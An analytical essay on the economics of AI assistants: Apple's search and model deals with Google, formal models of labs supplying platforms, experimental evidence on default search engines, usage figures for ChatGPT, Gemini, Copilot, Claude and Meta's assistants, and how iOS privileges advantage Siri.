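Google and Apple kept the details of their deal secret until the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. Google paid Apple $20 billion for 2022, according to court documents cited in MacRumors' *Google Paid Apple $20 Billion in 2022* (2024). *Google's lawyer cringes in court when expert reveals confidential revenue figure* (Nylen, 2023) reported that Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, said the company gave Apple 36% of the revenue it earned from search advertising through Safari.

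If the 36% applied to 2022, Google earned about $56 billion from Safari searches that year and kept about $36 billion of it, before its own costs. Apple was the biggest of several partners. Google paid $26.3 billion for default positions in 2021, when its search advertising brought in $146.4 billion, according to testimony reported by Fortune (2023).

Apple reportedly pays $1 billion a year for Google's models, about a twentieth of what Google paid Apple for search in 2022. Google pays Apple for search because Google earns the advertising money. Someone who types "hotels in Lisbon" into Safari lands on Google's results page, where hotels and travel sites pay Google for clicks. Apple supplied the user but has nothing to charge the hotels for, so it takes its share from Google.

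When the same person asks Siri AI about hotels in Lisbon, the answer comes from Apple's product. Google gets no page on which to sell ads, and most users will not know it was involved. Before the deal was final, Neowin's *Apple to pay $1 billion per year* reported that Apple planned to treat Google as a behind-the-scenes supplier. Google can earn money from this arrangement only by charging Apple, while Apple earns its return by selling phones and services.

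Apple also pays other suppliers of Siri AI. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple has set aside a pool of money for news publishers and divides it based on how much Siri uses their reporting.

Which company pays the other is a poor guide to which has more bargaining power. In search, Google paid Apple $20 billion but kept almost two thirds of the Safari revenue. Apple, which is paying Google $1 billion for models, may be keeping nearly all the value of a better Siri.

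Microsoft's attempt to replace Google helps to explain how Google kept so much of the revenue. Microsoft reportedly offered Apple 90% of the revenue if its search engine, Bing, became Safari's default, according to heise online. To match the 36% Apple received from Google, Bing would have had to earn 40 cents for every dollar that Google earned from the same users, since 90% of 40 cents is 36 cents. Apple evidently doubted that it would. The judge in the case, Amit Mehta, wrote that Google's partners "cannot afford to go elsewhere", as quoted in The Verge's breakdown of the ruling. Google's payments made up about 17.5% of Apple's operating profit in 2020. So Apple, which owned the users, still depended heavily on the one supplier that could make so much money from them. Mehta later barred exclusive search contracts but still allowed Google to pay for default positions, according to Bloomberg's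 *Apple Gains on US Ruling That Spares Search Deal With Google* (2025).

Apple's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was closer to the search deal. Siri could pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, which answered under its own name. Neither company paid the other at the start, but Apple was to get a cut of any new subscriptions that OpenAI sold through Apple's products, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership* reports that OpenAI expected billions of dollars a year from the agreement and was so disappointed by May 2026 that it was considering legal action. An OpenAI executive complained that Apple had not explained how the agreement would bring in customers and had asked OpenAI to "take a leap of faith and trust us".

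A revenue share worked well for Google because every ordinary search in Safari went to it automatically. OpenAI's income depended on Apple's choices about how often Siri suggested ChatGPT and how easy it was to subscribe. OpenAI had also lost much of its bargaining power by the time it saw the results. Google took less risk in supplying its models to Apple if Apple's reported yearly payment doesn't depend on how many people use Siri.

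The two Apple–Google deals also affect each other. If people ask Siri AI questions they used to type into Safari, Google loses the advertising revenue and Apple loses its 36%. Apple's income from search has already slipped, apparently because people are changing how they search, according to AppleInsider's *Google's AI search monetization failure is costing Apple revenue* (2026). It is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to assistants, but Siri AI is probably too new to account for much of it.

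A supplier can demand compensation for lost revenue only if refusing the deal would protect that revenue. The lab in the right-hand column of the table gets $3 billion for its lost app revenue, but Google was probably in a weak position to ask Apple for similar compensation for lost searches. Anthropic was ready to supply Apple at $1.5 billion a year, so people would probably have moved from Safari to Siri even if Google had refused.

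If Apple sold advertising in Siri, it would collect money from the hotels in Lisbon, and Google would have good reason to ask for a share when the contract came up for renewal.

### What formal models add

The worked example takes the value of the assistant and the number of suppliers as given. Economists have started to build mathematical models in which companies can change factors like these. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a lab merges with the company that turns its model into a product. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) studies when a lab would give its competitors worse service than it gives itself. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) looks at a lab that supplies two competing companies.

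| Assumption | Xu and colleagues | Besanson | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of AI models | One at first, then two | One | One |
| Buyers | One | Several, all alike | Two, both alike |
| Supplier has its own product for users | Only after a merger | Yes | No |
| What the supplier decides | Its fee and how open to make its model | Its price and the quality of service for each buyer | Its fees for fine-tuning and for use |
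| Buyer can switch supplier | Yes, in the second period | Partly | No |

All three assume that the supplier sets its terms and buyers can only respond. This is realistic for a start-up that rents Claude through an API, but Apple and Amazon negotiate. None of the three includes a payment from the lab to the owner of the users, like those made in search. They are therefore little help in judging whether Apple or Google is stronger, but more useful for predicting how a lab's behaviour changes when, for example, it launches its own assistant.

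#### Merging the lab and the platform

Xu and colleagues model a company that adapts a lab's AI model for its users over two periods. Adapting the model costs less if the lab is more open, which can mean anything from providing good documentation to making the parameters downloadable. The company's engineers also learn how the model behaves, so adapting it again costs less. In the second period, a rival lab offers an alternative. The engineers' experience doesn't help them adapt the new model, but they can reuse any public tools that the first lab released.

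The company stays with the first lab if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, where Q₁ is the effort it put into adapting the model in the first period, k is how much that experience helps later, and η₁ is the first lab's openness. A lab that wants to keep its customer can therefore be less open. It can also charge a low fee at first, so that the customer puts more effort into adapting the model and has more to lose by leaving. This could be why a lab would accept a low price from a large platform company, although nobody has shown that Google had this in mind with Apple.

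A merger removes the fee between the two companies, which makes adapting the model more profitable, so the merged company does more of it. But the merger also ties the company to one lab's model, even if the rival lab's model would be cheaper to adapt.

With the values that Xu and colleagues use for their charts, and no learning at all (k = 0), their formulas give the following:

| | Separate companies | Merged company |
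|---|---|---|
| Effort in the first period | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Effort in the second period | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Joint profit of the first lab and its customer | 43.4 | 31.3 |

The merged company does twice as much work in the first period but falls far behind in the second, when the separate company switches to the rival. The merger does better the more experience with the first model matters, and in this example it becomes more profitable once k is above about 0.12.

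This suggests that a platform company considering buying a lab should ask how much of what its engineers have learned about one AI model would still be useful with another. If most of it would, there is less reason to merge. Xu and colleagues also find that a merged company loses less if it can keep using rival models for some of its work. Microsoft, which depends mostly on OpenAI, has been adding Anthropic's models to Copilot.

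Two of the assumptions fit assistants badly. The first is that the labs' models start out equally capable, but Apple picked its supplier partly on capability and could reasonably worry about which lab would be ahead in two years. The second is that the first lab releases public tools, which are the main reason switching is attractive in the economic model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. If the labs release nothing reusable and k is zero, the merged company always earns more in these equations because it avoids the fee. Xu and colleagues leave out the main danger of being tied to one lab, which is that another may build something much better.

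The buyer in their model also chooses its effort without considering the second period. Apple does think ahead, since it has negotiated the right to distil Gemini and reportedly wants to replace it.

#### A supplier that competes with its customers

Olson worries that Google could use its position as supplier against Apple. Besanson works out when a lab has a reason to do something like this. For example, a lab might sell its model to several travel assistants and also run its own. It could slow down its competitors' requests at busy times, limit how much text they can send or keep some features to itself. Some of the competitors' users would then move to the lab's assistant, but some competitors would close or change supplier, and the lab would lose their API fees.

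Besanson expresses this as a gap between the quality of service that the lab gives itself and the quality it gives each competitor:

Gap = (1/γ) × { α·m·s_L·[(1 − s_L) + s] − p·ρ·η/q }

The first part inside the braces is the gain from winning users, which depends on how much of an assistant's quality comes from the AI model (α), the lab's profit margin on its own assistant (m), the lab's market share (s_L) and each competitor's share (s). The second part is the lost API revenue, which depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a competitor is in the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service (η) and the quality competitors now get (q). The remaining term, γ, is how quickly the lab's costs rise with quality.

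A lab has more reason to discriminate when its own assistant is very profitable, and less when it earns a lot from API customers who could easily leave. In April 2026 Besanson rated the risk highest for Google and also high for OpenAI, which got about 66% of its revenue from ChatGPT. Anthropic's consumer business looked safe because about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses and the API. Six months later Anthropic announced Duet. If Duet becomes a large business, makers of competing assistants will have more reason to worry about relying on Claude.

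The paper's numerical estimates are much weaker than this reasoning. Besanson gives Google a gap of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but readers can't reproduce this figure from the formula, although Besanson writes that they can. With the values listed for Google (α = 0.80, m = 0.40, γ = 1 and 20 competitors), the first part of the formula is at most about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. Subtracting the lost API revenue, again with the listed values, makes the gap negative, which would mean Google has no reason to discriminate. The ranking of companies is plausible, but it rests more on Besanson's judgement than on the equation.

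Besanson also describes less obvious tactics. A lab can offer developers generous terms while they are building on its model, then worsen them once switching has become expensive. An assistant's owner can have it send requests to the owner's services when another company's would be better, and is more tempted to do so if users cannot tell. A lab can also keep its strongest model for itself and a few partners. Besanson points out that this may be justified when the model is dangerous, as Anthropic argued when it restricted its first Mythos model to selected organisations in April.

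A small delay in every answer would be much harder to prove than Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of Windsurf's access to its models. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a lab's own app and its API for several months and comparing the results, but found no systematic public data of this kind. Even a consistent difference could have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of computing power.

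The assumption of a single supplier fits worst. Besanson acknowledges this and notes that software for routing requests between labs weakens the incentive to discriminate. A supplier that mistreats a company risks losing its business if the company can move its requests to another lab within hours. In Apple's case, only Cloud Pro, which runs on Google's machines, is exposed to such discrimination.

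#### A supplier with two competing customers

Google supplies both Apple and Samsung, which compete with each other. Qian and colleagues analyse a similar situation. Two companies pay a lab to fine-tune its AI model on their data, then pay again each time a customer uses the result. Demand for the first company's product is

d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ_p(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two companies' prices and q₁ and q₂ are the quality of their products. θ_p is how readily customers move to the cheaper product, and θ_q how readily they move to the better one. The lab sets its fees first. The companies then decide how much fine-tuning to buy, and after that they set their prices.

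If customers pay more attention to quality (a higher θ_q), the lab's profit always rises and the two companies' profits always fall. Each company buys more fine-tuning to get ahead of the other. Because they are alike and both do it, neither gets ahead, and the lab collects the fees. The lab can also charge more for fine-tuning because both companies need it more.

Price competition has a less predictable effect. When the companies cut their prices, more people use the products and the lab earns more in usage fees. But each sale brings in less money, so the companies have less reason to pay for better quality, and the lab sells less fine-tuning. If competition over quality was already strong, this loss outweighs the extra usage fees and the lab's profit falls. The two companies can even end up better off, because the lab may lower its fees to persuade them to keep fine-tuning.

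The result about quality is more relevant for phones. If buyers started to choose between an iPhone and a Galaxy because of the assistant, Google could earn more from both manufacturers. It isn't clear that many people choose a phone this way.

The rest of the model is a poor match for Apple and Samsung. Siri AI comes free with the phone, so the two companies do not compete on the price of an assistant. They are also far from alike, because Samsung relies on Google for Android as well as Gemini. Google sells its own Pixel phones and runs its own assistant, which gives it a reason to hold back that the neutral lab in this model lacks. If Samsung could easily turn to OpenAI or an open-weight model, Google would have trouble raising its fees even if the two phone makers competed fiercely.

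Payment terms also affect how the profit is divided. A lab that charges for each use earns more as soon as its customers' products become popular. Apple's cloud-computing contract with Google could be worth several billion dollars over time, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 9to5Mac. If the bill depends on how much computing Siri uses, Google earns more when Siri gets busier. If the fee is fixed, Google would have to wait until the contract is renewed to benefit from that growth.

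## Whether a default position wins users: the evidence

A phone maker can bargain hard with an AI lab only if people use the phone's default assistant. Google clearly believes defaults matter, given how much it pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. But ChatGPT became the most widely used assistant even though OpenAI has no phone operating system, and Microsoft has struggled to get people to use an assistant that comes with Windows.

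### Why people stay with a default

Suppose a phone opens Gemini when its owner holds down a button, and she never changes this. She may not have realized she could. She may prefer ChatGPT but find it too much trouble to look for the setting. Or she may think Gemini is better.

Usage figures look the same for three kinds of Gemini users, who respond differently when offered a choice. Those who like ChatGPT more but had never thought of changing may switch just because somebody asks. Those put off by the settings will switch once somebody guides them through the process. Those who prefer Gemini will keep it either way.

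Her preference may also rest on a mistake. If she thinks ChatGPT is poor because she has never used it, using it for two weeks might change her mind, but neither the question nor the help will.

### An experiment with Google and Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested these explanations on people searching the web from a computer. In spring 2024 they recruited American adults through Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample is the 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start.

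The researchers assigned the Google users to groups at random.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | About 1% throughout |
| Choice | Asked which search engine people wanted and guided them through the setting | 0.7% before, 1.9% after |
| Two weeks on Bing | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked people to choose | 60% during the two weeks, 22% at the end of the study |
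| Two days on Bing | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% during the two days, about 40% from the fourth week |

Asking people to choose made almost no difference, so most of the Google users had not stayed with Google out of forgetfulness or laziness. Trying Bing made a large difference. A third of those who accepted $10 to use it for two weeks kept it when the researchers then asked them to choose. In an exit survey, 66% of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

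For some of the people using Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on every page. These people rated the relevance of Bing's links about as low as Google users had rated it before trying Bing.

The two-day group got no reminder to switch back. Among those who accepted the $10, Bing's share fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. This slow decline suggests forgetfulness, because if effort had been the obstacle, people who cared enough would have gone back at once and the rest would have stayed. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or thought it too much trouble.

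The study also included 65 people who used Bing at the start, mostly because it is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. When the researchers asked some of them to choose a search engine, Google's share of their searches rose from 3.8% to 18%. More people seem to stay with a default they don't prefer when the product is weaker, though this group was very small.

Allcott and colleagues put the explanations into one formula for the share of people who end up with the search engine that is not their default:

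s = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − σ(1 − δ))

φ is the fraction of people who never think about the choice, Δ is how much better the other search engine seems than the default, and σ is the one-off switching cost. People value each fortnight at δ times the one before, so σ(1 − δ) spreads the switching cost over all their future use. The function S converts the result into the fraction of attentive people who switch. Tastes differ, so this fraction is rarely zero or one.

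The researchers estimated that σ is close to zero and that φ, the share of people who are inattentive, is 34%. Bing could therefore get at most 66% of the users of a browser whose default is Google, even if every attentive person preferred Bing. Even so, few people in the choice group left Google, because most of the inattentive people would have picked it anyway.

The researchers used these estimates to simulate several changes to the market. If people knew how good both search engines were, paid attention and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. A choice screen that made new users of Google's Chrome browser pick a search engine would add only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but it would leave people worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would be stuck with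 Bing.

Real choice screens seem to have had similarly small effects. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) studied the effects of European and Russian regulators' interventions against Google. According to Allcott and colleagues' summary of the results, the screen that Google introduced on Android devices in the European Union had a fairly small effect. This matters for assistants because it covers phones, which the Bing experiment did not. In an earlier survey experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, Vásquez Duque (2022) gave some participants a default search engine and made others choose one. Making people choose changed little there too, and mistaken beliefs about quality again helped Google.

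The Sloan Foundation and several universities paid for the Bing experiment, and Microsoft supplied search data. Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation. They registered their analysis plan before collecting data, which limits how much these ties could influence the main results. A bigger worry is that people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch search engines for $10.

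### What carries over to assistants

An assistant is harder to judge without using it than a search engine is. Nobody can tell from an advertisement whether an agent will rebook a flight properly. Making an assistant the default gets people to try it when they otherwise would not have, as Siri AI may now do for many iPhone owners who use ChatGPT.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge unfamiliar assistants as they misjudged Bing. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American assistant users in June and concluded that people's trust in an assistant comes more from using it than from its reputation. Profound's *Platform choice, privacy and task allocation in the consumer AI assistant market*, which appears to describe the same survey, adds that Claude had the largest gap between the ratings of users and non-users. But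 people who dislike Claude presumably stop using it, which would produce a gap even if trying it changed nobody's mind. The Bing experiment avoided this problem by randomizing who got the offer.

A trial helps a product only if it is better than people think. Bing users who spent two weeks on Google were no more likely to use it afterward than Bing users whom the researchers had only asked to choose a search engine, apparently because they already knew how good Google was. Being the default may hurt an assistant that disappoints people on their first try.

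Assistants are also easier to use side by side than search engines. In the search experiment, Google users made almost 98% of their searches on Google. A phone owner can leave Gemini as the assistant that the phone's button opens and put ChatGPT's app on the home screen, without changing any setting. The default search engine was also the best-known one, but the best-known assistant is ChatGPT, which most people had to find and install, so inattention can't be the reason they use it.

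Reversing the order of Bing's search results reduced its market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Searchers can scroll down to a better link, but someone whose agent books the wrong flight will presumably be less forgiving, so quality should matter more for agents than it did in this experiment.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI counts weekly users, while Google counts monthly users. Someone who opens an assistant once in October appears in the monthly count but in only one of the weekly counts, so a product's monthly count is always at least as high as its weekly count.

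OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* put ChatGPT at more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers. In late July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly users, seven months after the date by which OpenAI had hoped to pass that number. On September 29, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include some people who use only OpenAI's other products.

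Gemini's monthly user figures come from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to 950 million in the second quarter of 2026 and more than a billion in the third. Alphabet's October results did not include the number of daily users or paying subscribers.

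OpenAI's lead is therefore larger than the difference between 1.2 billion and 1 billion. Sensor Tower (2026), which sells estimates of app use, reported that ChatGPT's mobile app alone passed a billion monthly users in May, about three months before Google announced the same number of monthly users for Gemini.

Android and Chrome probably helped Gemini a good deal. Google announced on August 11 that Gemini had reached a billion monthly users, when Google's new flagship model was late and competitors had released stronger ones. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* calls Google's audience its main asset during this period and describes the billion as people using the app across Google's "ecosystem". That may include people who reached Gemini through a phone button without seeking it out. They are still users, and Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches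 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports that daily users tripled in a year.

But Google had owned Android for about two decades when Gemini began to grow quickly, so something else must have changed as well. One possible explanation is the image generator nicknamed Nano Banana, which ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT* credits with part of Gemini's growth in 2025. Google may also have placed Gemini more prominently.

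The following figures from 2026 put the assistants side by side. All except the last row are for the United States.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who have ever used it, February | 44% | 24% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Visitors from a computer, March | 33.9 million | 10.7 million | 5.0 million | – | 2.7 million |
| Main assistant of people who use one, June | 58% | 25% | – | – | 7% |
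| Share of prompts, June | 50% | 30% | – | – | 11% |
| Minutes per user per month | 215 | 100 | – | – | 120 |

The first row is from Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), a survey by a non-profit that doesn't sell an assistant. Comscore (2026), which sells audience figures to advertisers, measured the number of visitors. The data on main assistants are from Zou's survey, and the minutes are from Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

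The prompt data come from another Comscore report, based on a panel of 500,000 to 1 million people who agreed to let the company track them. Guaglione (2026), in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, reports that since January ChatGPT fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini rose from 17% to 30% and Claude from 2% to 11%.

People were not necessarily leaving ChatGPT when its share of prompts fell from 70% to 50%. If the total number of prompts grew by 40% between January and June, ChatGPT received as many in June as in January. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, reports that ChatGPT had 99 million visitors across computers and phones in June, up from 59 million a year earlier.

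Claude's rise is hard to explain by defaults, because Anthropic has no phone, browser or social network to put it in. Some of the rise may have come from anger at OpenAI. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that many people deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Conversations with Claude from computers rose from 1.1 million in October 2025 to nearly 40 million in April, then fell to 22.3 million in June.

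Gemini looks more like a product with a strong default position. It reaches many people, but they spend less than half as much time with it as ChatGPT users spend with ChatGPT. They are also less likely to pay. In Profound's figures, 18% of Gemini users were on a paid plan, compared with 32% of ChatGPT users and 34% of Claude users.

ChatGPT's lead over Copilot is also smaller among older people. In the Pew survey, 61% of people aged 18 to 29 had used ChatGPT and 17% had used Copilot, a ratio of more than three to one. Among people over 65, the figures were 19% and 10%, or less than two to one. Use of Meta AI, which Meta built into its social apps, varied little with age. Perhaps older people are less inclined to install an assistant but will try one that is already in the apps they use.

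Google can also reach people who never open an assistant. By June 2026, 39.4% of Google searches on computers in Comscore's data had an AI-written summary above the links, up from 25.8% eleven months earlier. These summaries probably answered some questions that people might otherwise have asked ChatGPT, and neither company's user count would reflect that.

### Copilot at home and at work

A good model and a default position do not seem to be enough for Microsoft's Copilot to match ChatGPT. Copilot comes with Windows and runs largely on OpenAI's models, but in March Comscore counted nearly seven ChatGPT visitors for every Copilot visitor on computers, where Microsoft is strongest. That count may miss people who use Copilot inside Windows or Word, but Pew's survey, which asked people what they had used, also found Copilot far behind.

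Copilot's position in offices is different, because employers choose the software. *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Microsoft had sold 30 million seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot by July. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives a total of 470 million paid seats in October for Microsoft 365 as a whole, which includes Word, Excel and Teams. If these numbers are comparable, about 6% of Microsoft 365 seats had the paid Copilot.

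This is weaker evidence against defaults than it may seem, because employers usually have to pay extra for the full Copilot, so most office workers do not have it by default. Microsoft now sells a package, E7, that includes Copilot, and says it has millions of paid seats. If many employers move to E7, more workers will get Copilot without anyone deciding that they need it.

A seat is a licence, and an employer can pay for one that nobody uses. In its October results, Microsoft said daily users of Copilot had grown by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. This growth is fast, but Microsoft gave no number of Copilot users, so the starting point is unknown.

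Many workers pick an assistant other than the default when they can choose. Using a survey by PYMNTS, a business news and research company, Webster (2026) found in *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* that the ranking of assistants at work changes completely once workers have a choice. Webster also compared people who use an assistant at work with people who have only used it privately, to estimate how much use at work adds to use at home. The estimate was 10 percentage points for Copilot, 9 for Gemini and Claude, and 4 for ChatGPT. Being given Copilot at work therefore seems to win it some private users, as two weeks of using Bing did for Bing. But jobs that come with Copilot may attract people who like such tools, and a survey cannot rule that out.

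Other workplace figures differ widely. TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate* (2026) gives Copilot only about 1% of the time that office workers spent on AI tools, a share that had hardly changed in years, while Gemini had 14% and Claude 9%. That low, flat share is hard to reconcile with fivefold growth in daily users. Tracking software that records which program is open could easily count Copilot in Word as Word, which would explain some of the difference. In Profound's survey, by contrast, Copilot's share was twice as high for work tasks as for personal ones.

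Claude ranked first in a poll on Blind, a site where professionals discuss their employers anonymously. The American Bazaar reports that 31.7% of respondents across all employers used it as their main AI tool at work. Blind's users choose whether to answer, and they are hardly typical of office workers, but the result suggests that some employees of large technology companies prefer a competitor's assistant to their own employer's.

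People with paid access to an AI assistant tend to use it more for work, whether they or their employers pay. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 38% of employed people on free plans used AI for work at least as much as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own plan and 76% of those whose employer paid. Epoch could not tell whether employers were causing people to use AI more for work or buying licences for people who already wanted them.

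### Meta AI and Muse

Meta put Meta AI, its older assistant, into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which gives it one of the largest audiences of any assistant. Sensor Tower estimates that it has less than 5% of the market, compared with 46% for ChatGPT at the end of May, according to The American Bazaar. Sensor Tower counts people who use an assistant's own app or website, so it probably misses many who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp. But only 14% of American adults told Pew they had ever used Meta AI, so seeing it on screen several times a day has not led most Americans to try it.

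Muse had the same company and social apps behind it, yet it gained its first 10 million users within weeks, probably because it does more. Its users also had to set it up themselves, so they differ from people who tap the Meta AI button by accident. Meta's apps still helped people learn that Muse existed, and few start-ups could have reached so many people so quickly.

About a quarter of these people used Muse on a given day, which is a good sign for a new app, but the figure is from October, when many were still trying it out. Claude's conversations from computers fell by more than 40% in the two months after its April peak. Muse's use could also fall once the novelty wears off, or it could keep growing as people connect more accounts.

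### Using several assistants, and the pull of memory

Most people seem to use one assistant for nearly everything. Comscore's *AI Assistants Go Mobile* (2025) found that more than 85% of people who used a top assistant used only one. ChatGPT's users were the least likely to use a second.

Comscore's March 2026 figures suggest that at most 23% of people who visited AI assistants from a computer used more than one. The seven assistants it listed had 54.6 million visitors when added up separately, but only 44.4 million different people visited any of them. The difference of 10.2 million comes from counting some people more than once. If each of those people visited exactly two assistants, they make up 23% of all visitors, and if some visited three or more, the percentage is lower. It doesn't include people who use ChatGPT on a laptop and Gemini on a phone, which is probably a common combination.

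PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* describes a similar pattern in its survey, where most people had tried only one assistant. The share who had tried ChatGPT was 35 percentage points higher than for Gemini and 53 points higher than for Copilot. If people rarely try a second assistant, being first matters a lot, and ChatGPT was first for most people. A default assistant on a new phone may have the most influence on people who have not yet tried any assistant.

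People who use several assistants tend to use them for different tasks. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users but handled a third of the programming tasks. This is a problem for a company that relies on a default position, because people can use its assistant for timers and quick questions and another for the work they will pay for.

Some of the companies behind these numbers benefit if the market looks divided. Comscore sells measurements across several assistants and Profound helps brands appear in AI answers, so both have more to sell when customers must keep track of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI's figures suggest a less divided market. It said that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined.

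A contributed article in GeekWire, using a survey by Recon Analytics, reports that 28.8% of workers say they would try another AI tool. Of those who pay for a better one, 24% do so because they want it to fit in with the systems they already use, which favours companies like Microsoft and Google. But saying yes to a new tool in a survey takes no effort, and the search experiment found that preferences can change a lot after two weeks of actual use.

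Memory could make it harder to switch assistants. An assistant that has learned its user's favourite airline seat and how she likes her emails written is more useful to her than a new one, and the difference grows with time. A search engine has much less of this kind of memory, so the near-zero switching cost in the Bing experiment may be too low an estimate for assistants.

It is still unknown how much an assistant's memory keeps users from leaving. Claude's growth shows that many people will start using another assistant, but they may have kept ChatGPT for the tasks where it has the most information about them. Long use doesn't prove that memory keeps people, because people who like an assistant both use it longer and tell it more. OpenAI or Google could measure the effect by turning memory off for a random group of new users and comparing their retention after six months with that of other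 new users.

Much of the information an assistant uses about a person is stored outside its own memory, in places like her email and contacts. A second assistant can read her email and contacts within minutes if she gives it permission. She would have to repeat only what she told the first assistant herself, unless she can transfer those notes.

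## Owning the phone: Apple, Google and Samsung

An iPhone has permissions for contacts, calendars and photos but none for text messages, so ChatGPT cannot read them even if the user wants it to, although Siri can. The company that writes a phone's operating system decides what apps may do on it, and can exempt its own assistant from the rules.

### What an operating system can give its own assistant

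An iPhone owner can start Siri with the side button, the words "Hey Siri" or a swipe down from the top of the screen, as Apple (2026) explains in its June announcement of Siri AI. ChatGPT opens from its icon, or from a widget or shortcut the owner has set up. In Japan, however, the law requires Apple to let people assign the side button to another voice assistant.

Siri can also see what is on the screen. Someone looking at a sports team's website can ask Siri to add all the home games to their calendar, and Siri takes the dates from the page. An outside app can't see what other apps display unless the phone's owner takes a screenshot or shares the screen.

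Siri uses Spotlight, the phone's search index, for anything that isn't on the screen. Spotlight covers messages, emails and photos, plus the content of other companies' apps if their developers add it. An outside assistant can use Spotlight to search only its own content.

Siri acts in other apps through *App Intents*, which are developers' descriptions of things their apps can do, written in a form that Siri can call. codemeetai (2026) warns developers in *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* that Siri now has no other supported way into their apps, and that an app without intents is invisible to it. ChatGPT on an iPhone cannot call another app's intents directly, but it can open the app, or the user can build a shortcut that connects the two.

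Apple's limits on background activity do less harm to outside agents. iOS suspends most apps soon after the user leaves them. An App Intent normally has 30 seconds to finish, according to Cassinelli's *siri ai*, though Apple has added a way to run longer. Crosley's *App Intents in iOS 27* describes Apple's example, a photo upload that kept failing at the 30-second limit and now continues while the user sees its progress and a stop button. Muse and dots avoid the problem by working mostly in the cloud.

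Most of these limits predate ChatGPT. They protect people by stopping apps from reading their messages and monitoring their screens, but they also favour Siri.

### Booking a table on an iPhone

Suppose an iPhone owner says: "Ana texted me about a restaurant. Book it for Friday and tell her."

| Step | Siri AI | An outside agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start while the phone is in a pocket | Yes | No, the owner has to open the app |
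| Find Ana's message | Yes | No, the owner has to paste it in |
| Check Friday's calendar | Yes | Yes, with permission |
| Book the table | Only through an app that supports it | Yes, on the restaurant's website |
| Text Ana | Yes | It can write the text, but the owner has to press "send" |
| Keep looking for a better time | No | Yes, in the cloud |

In December 2026, probably neither assistant can do all of this alone. Siri can find the message, but few booking apps are ready to work with Siri. The outside agent can make the booking but can't identify which restaurant Ana meant.

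The owner can fill the gaps by pasting Ana's message into ChatGPT and pressing "send" at the end. That takes perhaps 20 seconds, which matters little if the agent then spends ten minutes finding a table. For a reminder or a quick reply, these steps would take longer than doing the whole task by hand. Apple's privileges are therefore most useful for short tasks that people do many times a day.

Where the information is stored also matters. If Ana had written to a Gmail address, ChatGPT could have read her email from Google's servers without going through the phone's mail app. If she had used WhatsApp, Siri could find her message only if Meta had added it to Spotlight, and Meta would rather people used Muse.

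### How good Siri AI is

Apple released Siri AI on September 14, still labelled a beta. *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a long review by Viticci (2026) for the Apple news site MacStories, describes Apple's models as "vastly behind" the frontier. But the review credits Siri AI with three advantages that no other company can match on Apple's devices: the assistant is built in, has a lot of information about its user, and can work with the apps already installed.

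Viticci no longer needs ChatGPT to look up an actor's age or the meaning of a word, because Siri answers quickly and briefly. For harder questions, ChatGPT's reasoning and web search are still better. Siri AI also has no agent mode, so it cannot replace Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which Viticci uses for longer work. Siri won Viticci over by doing things in apps that no outside agent could, even though the actions were simple and the results sometimes wrong.

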